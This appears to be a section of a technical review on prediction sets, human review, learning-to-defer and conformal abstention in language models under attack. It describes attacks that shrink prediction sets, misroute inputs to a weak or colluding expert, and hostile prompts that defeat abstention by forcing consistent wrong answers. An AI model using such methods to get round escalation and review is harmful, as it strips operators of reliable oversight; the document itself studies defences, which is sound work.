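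Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be free to answer outside the prediction set. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions on 1,200 randomly distorted photographs, each with 16 possible labels. Participants either had to choose from the set (the strict rule) or could select "Other" and then any label (the lenient rule). Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The strict rule gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive setting of α.

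Participants were also more accurate with smaller sets, provided the sets contained the true label and the photographs were not too easy. Robust prediction sets are larger than ordinary ones, so they probably make a reviewer's task harder even without an attack. A set-size attack may raise both h and the number of reviews.

Under the strict rule, a person must choose from the prediction set, so they err whenever it omits the correct label. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study cases where a person would have been right alone but errs because of the set. They use conformal risk control to keep the frequency of such cases below a chosen limit, and find that a lower limit can reduce accuracy.

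An attack makes this problem much worse. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Gendler and colleagues, attacks reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets to about 30%. Under the strict rule, people could label at most about 30% of the attacked photographs correctly, even if they recognised every one. The strict rule worked best on ordinary photographs, but under attack it would remove a person's main advantage over the classifier.

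With robust coverage, the strict rule is easier to defend. Accepted errors and escalated inputs whose sets lack the true label are both misses, and together they make up at most a share α of all inputs on average. With α = 1% and 10,000 inputs a day, that is at most 100 misses a day on average. Any other errors on reviewed inputs occur when reviewers choose the wrong label even though the correct one is available. But all 100 misses could be among the 300 escalated inputs, and reviewers would then get at least a third of their cases wrong.

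*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined, and it outlines several possible strategies. This problem exists even without an attack. A set containing "cat" and "dog" does not show which label is more probable, and 90% coverage is an average over all inputs, not the probability that this set contains the true label. A reviewer who thinks the animal is a fox therefore cannot calculate whether to trust the set or their own judgment.

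### Attacks on the choice of reviewer

Some systems use a learned rule for escalation instead of a fixed one based on set size. In learning to defer, a second model called the rejector sends each input either to the classifier or to one of several experts. Developers train the rejector to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which counts wrong labels and any fee for consulting an expert.

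*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to attack the rejector with small perturbations to the input. An untargeted attack tries to send the input to anyone but the best choice. A targeted attack tries to send it to a particular expert, perhaps because that expert is weak or shares a per-case fee with the attacker.

The experiments tested both attacks on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, each correct 94% of the time on its own categories. The third was weak because it had only a few categories. The table compares the accuracy of a 2023 method by Mao and colleagues with that of SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral), the defence proposed in the same paper as the attacks.

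| Attack | Undefended | SARD |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards expert 3 (weak) | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD trains the rejector with a penalty that grows with how much a perturbation inside the ball can change the gaps between the scores of the classifier and the experts. Smaller changes make it harder for an attack to alter the choice among them.

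SARD lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 5.8 percentage points, so it improves overall accuracy only if an adversary alters more than about 15% of inputs with the untargeted attack. If the adversary alters 5%, the undefended system is right on 70.0% of all inputs and SARD on 66.1%. An operator who cares most about the attacked inputs may still prefer SARD at a lower attack rate.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a rejector that comes close to the best possible value of the training objective also comes close to the best possible worst-case deferral loss. This is narrower than the guarantee of optimal allocation under attack that they claim for their method. The theorem does not certify that a trained rejector will make the same choice throughout the perturbation ball. Randomized smoothing could provide such a certificate, because the rejector is a classifier whose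 labels are the available reviewers.

The experiment also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the answers of the classifier or the experts, so the losses in the table come only from bad routing. A real attack could also fool the classifier. The researchers mention overload as a danger, but their experts can take any number of cases at a fixed cost. An attack that sent all 10,000 inputs in the earlier example to one expert would leave most of them without review.

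### When the reviewer is a real safeguard

Review helps most when the reviewer and the classifier make different mistakes. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a person may be the most robust defence against adversarial examples, which by definition do not fool people. They did not test this, and the definition leaves out attacks that do fool people. A person will usually recognise a cat despite faint pixel noise, but may be deceived by a forged document or a false claim in a message.

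To detect deceptive text, a reviewer needs information that the adversary does not control. For example, a reviewer who only rereads a suspicious payment request has the same evidence as the classifier, but could get more by phoning the customer.

A prediction set can also lead a reviewer to repeat the classifier's errors. Participants in the trial chose from the set at a rate close to its stated coverage. For objects that the classifier handled badly, such as bandages and batteries, people with its help tended to do worse than people without it. A similar loss is likely if an attack removes the true label from the set and the reviewer still believes the stated coverage. Asking for the reviewer's own answer before showing the set might reduce this influence.

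A stronger model can review far more inputs than people can, but an attack on the classifier may also work on the stronger model. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on confidence, for example, worked on a network without using its weights. Suppose a stronger model reviews all 735 escalated inputs and mislabels 10% of the unaltered ones. If it also mislabels 10% of the altered ones, it makes about 74 errors. If the attack works on it and it mislabels 60% of the altered ones, it makes about 299.

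The overloaded human reviewers made 50 errors and the policy of answering anyway added 152, for a total of 202. The stronger model makes fewer errors only if it mislabels fewer than about 39% of the altered inputs. The operator can't infer the model's error rate on attacked inputs from its accuracy on clean ones, and so has to measure it directly.

### Abstention in language models

A language model can phrase an answer in countless ways, so there is no short list of labels from which to form a prediction set. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, reduce the problem to a choice between giving one answer and abstaining:

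1. The model answers the question once without randomness and ten more times with it.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten answers agree with the first.
3. The system gives the first answer if the number of matches is at least λ, and abstains otherwise.

Conformal risk control sets λ using questions with known answers. If new questions are exchangeable with these, the expected share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly is at most α. The formula bounds this accepted-error rate, not selective risk, although the researchers describe the bound as a limit on the share of hallucinations among responses.

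The experiments used Gemini Pro, a model from 2023. One dataset asks when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them during the day. With α = 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 6.5% of all questions wrongly and abstained on 11.2%, which gives a selective risk of 7.3%. With the probability of the answer's wording as the confidence measure, the system abstained on 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly. On trivia questions with short answers, the two measures performed about equally well.

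These error rates depend on an automatic grader, because correct answers can differ in wording. For the dataset about visits, the researchers calibrated the grader on 100 answers they had checked by hand. They conclude that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. An operator who needs a true error rate of at most 10% would therefore have to choose α = 5%.

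Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did not test hostile prompts, and their guarantee does not cover them. They acknowledge that comparing answers cannot reveal an error when the model is completely sure of it. If a prompt led the model to the same wrong answer every time, all ten comparisons would match and the system would accept the answer. An attacker could also make the answers vary, which would force an abstention and give reviewers more work. The instructions for comparing answers include the question itself, so a hostile question could also affect the count of matches directly. The method does not bound how much a permitted change to the question can alter that count, which robust coverage would require.

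Later work relaxes the assumption that questions keep coming from the same source. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares abstention methods over streams of 30,000 questions, using GPT-5.4 and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. "Bandit feedback" means that the learner receives feedback only on the action it takes, so after abstaining it may never receive feedback on whether its answer would have been right. In the experiments on shifting data, the questions switch once or repeatedly between two public collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. These switches test whether the threshold adapts to unfamiliar questions, but nobody wrote the questions to mislead the model. A hostile user could choose each question based on earlier answers, and could also give false feedback if the service learns from user ratings.
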